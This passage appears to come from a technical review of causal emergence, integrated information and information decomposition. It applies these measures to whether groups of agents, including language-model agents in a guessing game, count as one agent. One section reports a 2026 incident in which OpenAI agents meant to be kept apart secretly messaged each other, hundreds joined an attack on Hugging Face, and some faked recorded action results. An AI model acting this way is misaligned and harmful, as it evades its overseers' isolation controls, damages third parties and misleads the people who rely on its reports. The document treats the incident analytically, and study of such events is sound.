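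Hoel could answer that he claims only that agents *can* emerge causally, not that everything with causal emergence is an agent. That is fair, but it means that a peak in EI is not enough to identify an agent. An agent also does not seem to need causal emergence. Engineers can in principle rebuild a program from reversible logic gates by keeping a record of each step. That rules out causal emergence in the machine as a whole, yet the program behaves exactly as before. If the original program was an agent, it would be odd to deny that the rebuilt one is.

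### Cutting a system at its weakest link

Integrated information is a better candidate for finding the boundary, because it depends on whether the parts of a system belong together. Later versions keep Tononi and Sporns's idea of looking for the weakest cut:

1. Measure how strongly the system, in its present state, specifies its own causes and effects.
2. Cut the system in every permitted way, replacing the influence across each cut with noise.
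3. Find the cut that makes the least difference, allowing for the size of the parts. The loss from this cut is the system's integrated information.

The switches in Lima and Oslo score zero as a pair, because a cut between them changes nothing. Supporters of the theory add a rule called *exclusion*, under which only the highest-scoring of several overlapping candidate systems exists as an entity in its own right. The same rule determines the grain, and Albantakis and colleagues, in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, call the highest-scoring grain the "winning" grain.

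In *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016), Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues tested simplified neuron-like systems and found that this score, like EI, can peak at a macroscale if the microscale is noisy or degenerate. Coarse-graining raises the score when the resulting macro elements are highly selective in their causes and effects and cannot be reduced to independent parts.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, updated the rules and gave three worked examples with noisy on/off elements:

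| System | Highest score without macro units | Score with macro units |
|---|---|---|
| Two elements, merged into one unit | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| Four elements, merged into two units | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| Eight elements, in two black boxes | 0.135 | 1.118 |

Each half of the third system is a *black box* of four elements. The state of one element over two time steps determines the state of the whole box, and the other three only support it from inside.

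The system with four elements shows that grain and boundary depend on each other. At the microscale, two separate pairs have the highest scores, 0.044 each, while all four elements together score only 0.020, so there seem to be two small entities. But if we treat each pair as one unit, the two units form a single system with a score of 1.004. We therefore cannot settle the boundary first and choose the grain afterwards.

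The new rules also stop a modeller from building a large entity out of unrelated pieces. In another example, two elements that do not influence each other score 0.024 each and zero as a pair, so they cannot form a macro unit. A very weak connection raises the pair's score to 0.005, but this is still too low because a unit must score higher than anything that could be made from its constituents.

Marshall and colleagues set each macro unit to its two states equally often, whatever that implies for the microstates, so the dispute about EI's equal weights applies here too.

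These scores also don't measure goals. Marshall and colleagues present integrated information as a measure of consciousness, and the systems in their table consist of a few noisy elements that influence one another. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) presents deterministic networks of on/off units that meet all of the theory's requirements, including exclusion, and can have arbitrarily large integrated information. The score depends on how the units influence one another, and it can be very high whether or not the network serves a purpose.

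### A simulated agent and its actions

In *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), Albantakis and colleagues applied these ideas to a simulated agent with sensors, motors and a small neural network. The network's integrated information is 0.032 at the microscale and 0.213 when they group its elements into black boxes.

They explain the difference by the effect of cutting one connection, the weakest link at both scales. At the microscale, the cut affects only the two elements it separates. At the macroscale, it also changes how two of the larger units act together on a third, and this greater damage gives the macroscale its higher score.

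The weakest-link rule leaves sensors and motors outside the highest-scoring system. A sensor that takes its input only from the world does not depend on the rest of the network, so cutting connections from the network to the sensor loses nothing. This boundary makes sense for a system that determines its own states, but it is strange for an agent, since most people would say that an animal's eyes and legs are part of the animal.

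Albantakis and colleagues use another calculation to find out what causes an action. It starts from an event that has already happened, such as the motors' command to move left, and works back to the earlier states that caused it. At the macroscale, units of the network acting together are a cause of the move, but at the microscale the move has no such joint cause. Unlike EI over a whole system, this calculation connects the inside of the agent to an effect outside its border. The macroscale result also fits the everyday idea that the agent moved left, rather than several of its components each contributing separately.

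Albantakis and colleagues studied one small system and did not search every possible grouping, so 0.213 may not be the true maximum. They also evaluated the macroscale by cutting connections between micro elements, a method Marshall and colleagues have since criticised because such cuts often run through the middle of units that are supposed to be whole. It would be worth recalculating the example under the 2026 rules. A more basic limitation is that the researchers knew from the start that they had built an agent. They showed that its network has a macroscale border and macroscale causes, but they did not show that the same calculations would separate agents from other things.

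### Dividing effective information into parts

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* offers another way to look for wholes, by dividing EI into what each part contributes alone and what the parts contribute only together. The second share is called *synergy*:

synergy = EI(all parts → next state) − Σ EI(one part → next state)

Setting all the states equally often makes the parts independent, so no two of them can supply the same information. Yang, Wang and Zhang prove that synergy is then never negative in systems with discrete states. The standard example of synergy is an XOR element, which switches on if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Neither input alone gives any information about the output, but the two together determine it.

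The next table compares synergy with EI and with the effect of a cut. The figures follow from the formula.

| System | EI (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Can we cut it in two without loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elements, each copies itself | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Two elements, each copies the other | 2 | 0 | No |
| Two elements, each takes the XOR of both | 1 | 1 | No |
| Two unconnected copies of the XOR pair | 2 | 2 | Yes |

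Neither EI nor synergy matches the last column. Two elements that copy each other depend on each other completely, yet they have no synergy, because each transmits its full bit on its own. More generally, synergy is zero in any system whose next state uniquely determines its present state, however densely its parts are connected. In the last row, synergy is high although the system consists of two unrelated halves.

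The fourth system also shows that synergy depends on how we divide the system. Yang, Wang and Zhang prove that the synergy among fine parts equals the synergy among coarser parts plus the synergy inside each coarser part. Here that is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 bits. Their system-wide figure uses the finest division, which always gives the largest value, whereas integrated information depends on the cut with the smallest loss. Synergy can therefore show that some parts of a system act jointly, but showing that all of them do requires testing the cut with the smallest loss.

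Coarse-graining can remove synergy while raising EI. In the ring of six AND gates, the synergy among the gates is 0.57 bits. Merging the gates into three pairs raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits, but each pair then copies the one before it, so synergy falls to zero. Yang, Wang and Zhang describe this as the macro variables absorbing the synergy of the microscale. If we took synergy as the mark of an agent and EI as the guide to its scale, the two criteria would conflict here, because the scale with higher EI has no synergy.

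They also trained a model to forecast air quality at a set of monitoring stations, then used the decomposition to find which stations influence one another in the model. Knowing these joint effects may help officials decide which cities should reduce emissions together, but nobody would call the stations an agent. Researchers who study groups of artificial agents also measure synergy, but they calculate it from observed behaviour rather than by setting every state equally often.

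### Why should only the maximum count?

The exclusion rule gives a definite answer, but for agents it is the most disputable part of integrated information theory. Marshall and colleagues use it to explain why individual brains are conscious and nations are not. If the people in a nation are the maxima, the nation cannot be an entity of the same kind because it overlaps with them. This is plausible for consciousness, since it is hard to imagine one experience inside another, but agents do seem to nest. A company can try to enter a new market while its employees try to finish work on time, and both descriptions explain what happens. A rule that lets only the company or only the employees count as agents would need an independent justification.

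The same rule makes entities appear and disappear abruptly. In the example of two weakly connected elements, each scores higher alone than the pair does. If the connection is much stronger, the pair scores higher and can become one unit. Somewhere in between, a tiny change in strength reverses the result, although the elements' behaviour hardly changes. For agents, it seems more natural to say that the group gradually becomes more unified.

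The border can also change over time, because integrated information depends on a system's current state. A network might have one border now and another a moment later, even if its connections stay the same. This fits poorly with Hoel's original argument that agents keep their identity while everything in them changes.

In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016), Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi found that one system can have local maxima of causal power at several scales. Marshall and colleagues now say that such maxima, perhaps including synapses, neurons and groups of neurons, help scientists understand how a brain works, but that only the absolute maximum is the substrate of consciousness. The local maxima may be more useful for finding agents. In 2017, Hoel said he found two views attractive, one in which the scale with the most causal power does all of the causal work and one in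 which the scales share it. His 2025 theory adopts the second view.

The search problem that limits EI applies here too, because identifying the maximum requires ruling out every alternative. Two on/off elements can form a macro unit in 14 ways, four elements in 65,534 and eight in about 10⁷⁷, even over a single time step. A macroscale that beats the microscale may still not be the maximum. Marshall and colleagues accept that for real systems the theory can only guide the choice of likely candidates.

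Finally, the rule rests on the claim that every experience is definite, with exactly one border and one grain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) also holds that the right grain for consciousness must be a property of the system itself, but it leaves open which criterion should pick out that grain, and lists integrated information and effective information among the candidates. We have no comparable reason to think that each agent must have exactly one border and one grain.

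## What have experiments on groups of artificial agents found?

Two recent experiments on groups of artificial agents test for emergence, but both draw on the theory of causal emergence that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) present in *Reconciling emergences*, not on Hoel's. Hoel asks whether a coarse description has more effective information (EI) than a fine one when an experimenter sets every state equally often. Rosas and colleagues ask whether a variable that describes a whole group, such as the centre of a flock, carries information about the future that no single member carries. They can answer this from a record of the group's behaviour, without intervening on it. The review *Emergence* (2025) also treats the two as separate theories.

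Rosas and colleagues also make a different comparison, claiming that the group variable can predict the future better than the members' states taken one at a time. This does not mean that the macroscale beats the microscale, because by the data processing inequality a complete list of the members' states predicts the future at least as well as the group variable does.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

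The theory relies on *partial information decomposition*, a method that sorts the information several sources provide about a target into kinds. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are fair coins and Y is the target:

| How Y depends on the coins | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both together | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X₁, and X₂ is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique to X₁ |
| The coins always match, and Y copies them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
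| Y is 1 if exactly one coin is 1 (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

Most real cases mix the kinds. The information from X₁ alone is the redundant part plus what is unique to X₁, and the same goes for X₂. The information from both together is the sum of all four quantities (one redundant, two unique and one synergistic). This gives three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a rule for one of the four, usually redundancy. A common rule takes the smaller of the two single-source figures. Whatever the rule,

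synergy = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + redundancy

so a larger estimate of redundancy also means a larger estimate of synergy.

Rosas and colleagues call a group variable causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries by itself. They prove that a system has such a variable if and only if its parts provide synergistic information about its future. The amount of this synergistic information, called the *emergence capacity*, depends on how we divide the system into parts, so a system may have emergent variables under one division and none under another.

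The simplest example from Rosas and colleagues is a row of on/off elements whose *parity* (whether the number of elements that are on is even or odd) tends to stay the same, while everything else about the next state is random. Parity predicts its own future, but no single element predicts anything. They call this *causal decoupling*. If the row's parity instead determines the next state of one particular element, they call it *downward causation*. The mechanism in that case is an ordinary XOR gate with every element as an input. As with Kim's table, the parts together can do what no part can do alone.

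### A criterion for larger groups

The number of kinds of information explodes as the number of parts grows, so Rosas and colleagues offer a shortcut. The researcher picks a group variable V and calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next)

Ψ is how well the group variable V predicts its own future, minus the sum of how well each part predicts that future. If Ψ is above zero, V is emergent; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

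A negative Ψ is inconclusive because redundancy can hide emergence. Suppose that ten agents all copy one coin, which keeps its value from one step to the next, and that V is the value of the coin. V gives 1 bit of information about its own next value, but so does each agent, and the sum over agents counts that same bit ten times, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. Now suppose that each agent also holds a random bit of its own, that the parity of these ten bits persists, and that V includes the parity. The parity adds a full bit of synergy, but Ψ is still negative, at 2 − 10 = −8.

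Rosas and colleagues applied the criterion to the Game of Life, on a 15 × 15 grid where two moving patterns meet. V recorded which types of pattern were present. Over 1,000 steps, Ψ was 0.58 bits, and V carried almost no information about any single cell. In a simulated flock of ten birds, where V was the flock's centre, the criterion was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. With no avoidance it was negative, because the centre was then so predictable from each single bird that redundancy dominated the score.

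A positive score does not show that the parts interact. Suppose the two unconnected switches in Lima and Oslo each start in a random position and stay there. Let V be the number of switches that are up. V's current value provides 1.5 bits about its next value, and each switch alone provides 0.5 bits, so Ψ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. V meets the criterion for causal emergence because neither switch alone reveals the total, even though the switches have no effect on each other. An experiment on a group of agents therefore needs good controls before its score can count as evidence of coordination.

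### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these ideas to language models playing a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues had used with people. In each round, every agent in a group of ten proposes a whole number from 0 to 50. The group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or learn the group's size. After each round they all receive the same message, "too high" or "too low".

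The game is hard for identical agents because if all ten make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 137, they will swing between 130 and 140 and never reach it. To win, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs. Human groups manage this by taking on different roles.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, varying the size of the group from 3 to 15 and the randomness of the model's answers. Each extra member cut the odds of winning by about 8%. For the main experiment he used groups of ten, with 200 groups for each of three prompts:

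- **Plain:** the rules of the game and advice to use binary search, which means guessing the middle of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** the same, after a short description of a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others:** the same as the persona prompt, with an added instruction to think about what the other agents might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the "theory of mind" prompt.

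He then measured emergence with the practical criterion, using the group's error (its total minus the target) as V. For every pair of agents, he also calculated emergence capacity, which is the synergy between their present guesses about their next pair of guesses. He measured how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, and checked whether agents in the same group had settled into different habits. Because the records were short, he sorted the guesses into only two classes, low and high.

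Short records inflate measures of information, so Riedl compared each score with the scores of shuffled copies of the same game. The main results for GPT-4.1 were:

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above the shuffled level? | Yes | Yes | Yes, weakly (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents together predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
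| Differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Here p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group have some capacity for emergence, but that only the third prompt produces a group whose members differ from each other and work towards the same goal. In that condition, the predictive power came from pairs of agents, and adding a third agent to the best pair did not increase it. So the agents mainly lined up with the shared feedback. He found evidence that having personas mattered, but not that any particular persona did.

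### How strong is the evidence?

The practical criterion gives the weakest support. Only about 3.5% of individual groups scored significantly above their shuffled copies at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Riedl relies on pooling all the groups, which gives a very strong result, but the median excess was small (0.07 after he removed each agent's linear trend). He also reports the score minus the shuffled score, which is a sensible way to correct for short records, but a group with a score of −0.3 would then count as positive if its shuffled copies scored −0.4. The proof by Rosas and colleagues covers only scores above zero before this subtraction.

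The pairwise test has a different weakness, which is that it can find synergy between agents that never influence each other. Suppose two such agents each repeat their previous guess, low or high. Together they provide 2 bits about their next pair of guesses, and each alone provides 1 bit. Both of the redundancy rules that Riedl uses count 1 bit as redundant, although the agents have nothing in common, so the formula gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit of synergy. The decomposition of EI in the previous section gives zero for the same pair. Overestimating redundancy raises synergy in this formula, yet Riedl describes one of the rules as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy.

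Shuffling does not fully solve the problem. According to Riedl's appendix, he shuffled the rounds in blocks of two, in the same way for all ten agents. This breaks up each agent's habits along with any coordination, so a score above the shuffled level could come from agents that behave consistently without coordinating. Removing each agent's linear trend helps, but only with habits that follow a straight line.

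Riedl's strictest control addresses this more directly. He built an artificial agent that carries out binary search mechanically, and removed from the data whatever that agent would have done. When he also sorted the guesses into three classes instead of two, the pairwise synergy was significant only with the third prompt (p = 0.025). When he kept the three classes but removed only the linear trends, it was significant for the plain and persona groups but not for the third prompt (p = 0.991). Riedl attributes this last result to the small amount of data in each class, which is possible, but the verdict on the most interesting condition still depends on the choice of control.

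The measure of differences between agents does not use information theory and seems more robust. It also held for the other models Riedl tested, with 100 groups for each model and prompt:

| Model | Wins: plain | Wins: persona | Wins: persona and others | Groups whose agents differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 80–92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68–86% |
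| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64–86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89–97% |

Groups need more than agents with different habits to win. The smallest model's agents differed from one another in most groups, but the groups usually lost because they kept overcorrecting. Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers, and its agents often got stuck in endless loops when the feedback contradicted their binary search. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering it more than once. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results come from a single game, so they are a poor guide to how newer agents behave in ordinary work.

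### Synergy, redundancy and winning

Riedl also asked whether synergy helps a group to win. Winning groups stop playing, while losing groups have more rounds in which to develop patterns, so a simple comparison could make synergy look harmful. He therefore used only the first ten rounds of each game and adjusted for the roughly 23% of groups that had finished by then.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both (p = 0.014), and each strengthened the other's effect by 27%. Riedl's explanation is that redundancy keeps the agents aimed at the same target while synergy lets them make different contributions. This fits the game, since ten agents that all do the same thing overshoot the target, and ten that ignore the feedback don't converge on it.

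The link between synergy and success is still a correlation, because Riedl randomised the prompts but not how much synergy a group had. He estimated that the third prompt improved success by 3.4 percentage points through synergy, but this effect was borderline (p = 0.053). The overall win rate of the GPT-4.1 groups did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The experiment did not test whether ten agents do better than one, and Riedl says that this was not its purpose.

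### A simulated flock and its predator

In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) simulated much simpler agents, 100 birds on a grid, each facing one of four directions. Every bird estimates which way its neighbours are heading and tends to turn the same way, so aligned groups form over time. No bird has any representation of the flock.

Maisto and colleagues first ask whether the flock has a boundary of its own. They look for a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that separates the inside of a system from its surroundings, so that once the blanket is known, the surroundings give no further information about the inside. They report such a boundary around a group of birds, with some birds in the interior, some serving as the group's senses and some as its means of acting on the world. They take this as a formal sign of *joint agency*, with each bird remaining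 an agent as well.

They then made a predator appear at a random place for one step, once early in the run, when the birds were still disorganised, and once late, when a large flock had formed. Birds that sense the predator become stressed and turn at random, and the stress spreads to their neighbours. Alignment collapsed faster after the late appearance. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock. However, they had programmed the stress to spread in the same way both times, and a well-aligned flock has more alignment to lose.

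Over 1,000 runs, Maisto and colleagues decomposed the information that the headings of each of the 4,950 pairs of birds provide about which quarter of the grid the predator appeared in. As a control, they shuffled the predator's positions between runs.

- Single birds provided no detectable information, and neither did redundancy.
- Synergy was significant after the late predator but not, on average, after the early one.
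- For the late predator, it extended to pairs three and five squares apart. For the early one, it appeared only between adjacent birds.

This is probably another case of XOR. In a large flock, most birds face the same way, but that direction varies from run to run. One bird's heading therefore gives no information about the predator, while two birds facing different ways suggest a disturbance nearby. The difference is informative only if the two birds would otherwise face the same way, which would explain why the effect needs a large flock.

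This control suits its question better than Riedl's shuffling does, because it breaks exactly the link under study. But the information is available to an observer who can compare two distant birds, and Maisto and colleagues have not shown that the flock itself uses it. The birds respond to the predator by scattering at random. Calling this collective knowledge seems generous, since we would not say that two thermometers at opposite ends of a room know about a draught because their readings together reveal a temperature difference that neither reveals alone.

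### Better estimators for large groups

The double-counting of redundancy becomes worse with every agent added, so the criterion is least useful for the large groups that people most want to study. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the lost information back in steps. The simplest correction is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information that all n parts share about V next)

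In the earlier example of ten agents with a common coin and a persistent parity, Ψ was −8. The agents share 1 bit, so the corrected score is −8 + 9 = 1 bit, which equals the synergy. Further steps correct for information shared by all but one of the parts, then all but two, and so on, and each step takes more computation than the last.

Sas and colleagues tested the correction on simulated flocks of ten birds and on recordings of ten Japanese sweetfish in a tank:

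| Group | Original Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds that do not avoid one another (tight, circling flock) | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds with moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds with strong avoidance (almost random) | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Sweetfish, average of six recordings | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction finds emergence in the tight flock and the school of fish, both of which the original criterion missed. It is less clear whether the method avoids detecting emergence where there is none. The birds with strong avoidance hardly fly together, yet they score above zero even without the correction. Like the switches in Lima and Oslo, birds that keep moving as they did a moment ago will have a predictable centre whether or not they respond to one another. A useful control would be to apply the method to ten fish recorded in separate tanks.

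The original criterion holds for any definition of redundancy, but the corrected one depends on which definition is chosen. Sas and colleagues define redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any single source provides, a rule that finds shared information even between unconnected parts. For the two switches, the correction raises the score from 0.5 to 1 bit. The results also depend on the order of correction. Birds with moderate avoidance score highest after the first correction, but the tight flock scores higher than them after the full correction. Sas and colleagues say that this needs a finer exploration before a firm conclusion can be drawn.

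### Prediction or causation?

Hoel would object to calling any of this causal emergence, because he and Comolatti, in *Consilience in Causation*, do not accept mutual information between observed states as a measure of causation. Habits and hidden common causes can distort this measure.

Rosas and colleagues accept much of this. They say that with observational data, "causal" should be understood as predictive ability, in the economist Clive Granger's sense. If researchers obtain the probabilities by intervening, the same formulas apply and the results have a stronger meaning. They also object that Hoel's equal weights count transitions that the system may never make. This can make a large difference for a system that settles into one of several stable patterns.

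Both objections seem right, but they concern the two questions that Eberhardt and Lee separated: what a system actually does and what its mechanism could do. Unfortunately, the two theories share a name.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue for applying the observational theory to AI. They argue that researchers now call almost any good result from a group of agents "synergy" or "emergence", and that nobody can compare or dispute such claims without a shared definition. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system's parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They see information decomposition mainly as a common vocabulary, and do not ask researchers to give up simpler measures.

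This is a good argument for a definition, which makes claims of emergence possible to refute. But the two researchers developed the theory and ran the main experiment, so their assessment is not independent. They also say in their summary that the guessing game confirms emergence, a stronger claim than Riedl's mixed controls support. They concede that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the time step or the rule for redundancy, and that a claim holds only relative to those choices.

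They say that correlational decomposition alone does not justify a causal reading, and advise researchers to randomise something, such as a prompt, or to disable a component and see what changes. Work they cite on language models provides causal evidence of this kind. Removing the most synergistic attention heads (components that pass information between words) harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones.

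Riedl's guessing game meets this standard in one respect. He assigned the prompts at random, so the differences between conditions are effects of the prompts. This shows that a prompt changes how agents coordinate, but not that the group variable influences the agents. We know that it does in this game because the program calculates whether the total is too high and sends the result to every agent.

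Neither Riedl nor Maisto and colleagues calculated EI, so their results do not show at which scale a group of agents would have the most EI. Language-model agents would suit the calculation in one way, because an experimenter can write any history of the game into their prompts. If she classed the last guess of each of ten agents as low or high, she would have 1,024 starting states to set equally often. But the agents respond to the whole history, so she would have to hold the earlier rounds fixed or include them in the state, and including them would soon make the table too large to fill.

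As an easier intervention, the experimenter could leave the agents unchanged and send one group another group's feedback, so that the first group's total no longer affects the messages that group receives. If the synergy stayed the same, it would come from the agents' separate habits. If it disappeared, the better explanation would be that the agents influence one another through the total.

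## Can these measures decide whether a group of AI agents is one agent?

Nobody calculated effective information (EI) in the experiments on groups of agents, so this section uses a simpler group to show what calculating it would reveal. Suppose three agents each hold one view, yes or no, and update it at every step by some rule. The group has 2³ = 8 microstates. The example does not come from the literature, but its figures follow from Hoel's formulas.

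### Three agents and a vote

If each agent keeps its own view, every state leads to itself. EI is then 3 bits, the maximum for eight states, so no grouping of the states can raise it. Merging just two states lowers EI to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits.

Now suppose that all three adopt the majority view. Four of the states lead to three yeses and the other four to three noes, so the next state depends only on which side had the majority, and EI is 1 bit. If we group the states by majority, each of the two macrostates leads to itself and EI is still 1 bit.

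Finally, suppose all three agents say yes after a unanimous yes and say no otherwise. Only one of the eight states leads to a yes, so EI is 0.54 bits. Grouping the other seven into one state raises EI to 1 bit.

The table adds two rules, explained below. The groups are the best merger of two states in the first row and two macrostates in the others.

| Rule | EI in bits, eight states → groups | Effectiveness, eight states → groups |
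|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own view | 3 → 2.81 | 1 → 1 |
| All adopt the majority view | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 1 |
| All say yes only after a unanimous yes | 0.54 → 1 | 0.18 → 1 |
| Majority, but each agent errs 10% of the time | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.29 → 0.82 |
| One keeps its view, two toss coins | 1 → 1 | 0.33 → 1 |

In the original theory, the agents who follow the majority show no more causal emergence than the agents who ignore one another, while the agents who need unanimity show 0.46 bits. This is because the majority rule sorts the states into two groups of four, and EI cannot rise when the groups are equal in size. The unanimity rule sorts them into groups of one and seven, so EI can rise.

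It is hard to see why a change of voting rule should change the number of agents. If a board of eleven directors switched from majority voting to unanimity, its causal emergence would jump from zero to 0.99 bits, although the directors and the company would be the same. If anything, a board that any one director can block seems less able to act as a unit.

A voting rule can matter for agency, but for another reason. Suppose one director prefers plan A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and a third prefers C to A and A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a problem that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The board therefore has no best plan, and whoever sets the order of the votes can get any plan adopted. This is a good reason to doubt that the board has one goal. EI cannot detect this problem, because a transition matrix contains no preferences.

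The noisy majority is closer to how real groups work. Each agent tries to adopt the majority view but gets it wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority still comes out right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

so the group makes an error in 2.8% of steps while each member makes one in 10%. Macroscale EI is 0.82 bits. Microscale EI is 0.86 bits, because three yeses are better evidence of an earlier yes majority than two are, and grouping by majority discards that difference. No other grouping has more than 0.86 bits, which is the channel capacity. Hoel's theory therefore classifies the group as a case of causal reduction, although it corrects its members' errors, which is just what he says a macroscale does.

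Causal Emergence 2.0 seems to do better at first, because effectiveness rises with grouping in every row where the agents vote and stays the same where they ignore one another. But the last row has the same figures as the majority vote, even though no agent in it influences another. One agent always keeps its view, and the other two toss coins at every step. If we use sufficiency and necessity instead, the agents who never interact have the larger gain, 6/7 against 3/7. A gain of this kind shows that two states are enough to describe whatever is predictable about the group, but not that the agents belong together. We can find that out only by cutting the connections between them.

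### What an experimenter has to fix first

Three agents with one yes/no state each are easy to tabulate, but real groups can be much larger and more complicated. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many got tasks that turned out to be impossible.

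The next month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it warns may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The account is still detailed enough to show what an experimenter would have to settle before calculating EI.

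She would need a list of members. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 1,200 used the main message board and 700 took part in the attack. METR also counts 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% of which took part. The membership also kept changing. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. METR estimates that this newer agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. We cannot use EI to choose among these groups, because it adds up across agents that have nothing to do with one another.

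The experimenter also has to decide whether the board is inside or outside the boundary. Most of the influence between agents passed through it, so if she treats it as part of the surroundings and sets it at random, she removes the connections that might make the agents a unit.

Next, she would need a list of states. Suppose she records only whether each of the 533 agents is taking part in the attack. This already gives 2⁵³³ (about 10¹⁶⁰) microstates, although counting the participants would reduce them to 534 macrostates. But what an agent does next depends on everything it has read, as in Riedl's game. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Many lacked some of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained small tests in which agents had faked the recorded result of an action.

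A careless choice of states can also make uncoordinated agents appear coordinated. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. If the two states were "running" and "stopped", this would look like strong coordination.

The time step is no easier to choose. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, while an early "mailbox", where others could leave messages for one agent, received its first message from a partner after about five hours. With a step of one minute, nearly every agent would still be doing what it had done before, as in the first row of the table. With a step of one day, most would have moved to the same project. METR's transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions.

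Finally, the experimenter would need a distribution over messages. Giving every possible message equal probability would be useless, because almost all of them are gibberish that no agent would send. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ messages of 100 characters. She could instead give equal probability to each message on a list of realistic ones, but the result would then depend on the list. Suppose an agent joins a project after reading one particular message and ignores all the others. The EI from message to decision is 1 bit if the list has two messages, including that one, and 0.08 bits if it has a hundred.

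She could also use the messages the agents actually sent, but then she could not tell influence from similarity. About 95% of the agents ran on the same model. METR noticed that they often understood cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were near-copies working on similar tasks. Two such agents may make the same choice without either influencing the other. Riedl's guessing game avoided most of these difficulties by fixing the members, the rounds and the range of guesses in advance, but few groups outside a laboratory have all of these fixed.

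### Treating the group as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines collective agency in terms of goals instead of information. Under this definition, a group is a collective agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. Many philosophers also require the members to share intentions or to think about one another, but this definition depends only on behaviour.

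A *causal game* describes a situation as a diagram of causes and effects, in which some variables are decisions and others are chance events or payoffs. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that sets its value. A decision's mechanism is a policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation it can observe. Mechanisms can respond to one another, as when a customer changes what she buys because a shop changed its prices.

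A policy belongs to an agent if it responds rationally to some *utility function*, a score for how good each outcome is. It must do so in every context, that is, however we set the other mechanisms. The usual standard of rationality is the *best response*:

policy ∈ argmax E[utility], with all other mechanisms held fixed

which means that no other policy would give a higher expected utility in that context.

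An experimenter calculates EI by changing a system's state while keeping its rules fixed. Looking for an agent requires a different experiment, in which she changes the rules and checks whether the system's policy adapts to them. A perfect light switch has the highest EI possible with two states, but it fails this test because it would keep lighting the bulb even if the light began to ruin nearby paintings.

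The other half of the framework is *causal abstraction*, which connects a detailed model of the members with a simpler model of the group. The modeller combines detailed variables into coarser ones and translates interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention that has a translation,

summary(detailed model after the intervention) = simple model after the translated intervention

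where both sides are probability distributions. This resembles the closure condition, but it applies to changes in the rules as well as to the states. Because the equation must hold for each intervention separately, nobody has to decide how often to make each one, and the dispute about equal weights does not arise.

A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it as a single agent. Its members can still be agents in the detailed model, so a group of three can correctly be described as three agents or as one. In integrated information theory, by contrast, only one of several overlapping systems can count.

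### The actor and the critic

An *actor-critic* system is a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it. Its critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The system as a whole seems to pursue reward, even though the critic's goal is only accuracy and the actor's goal is only a high prediction.

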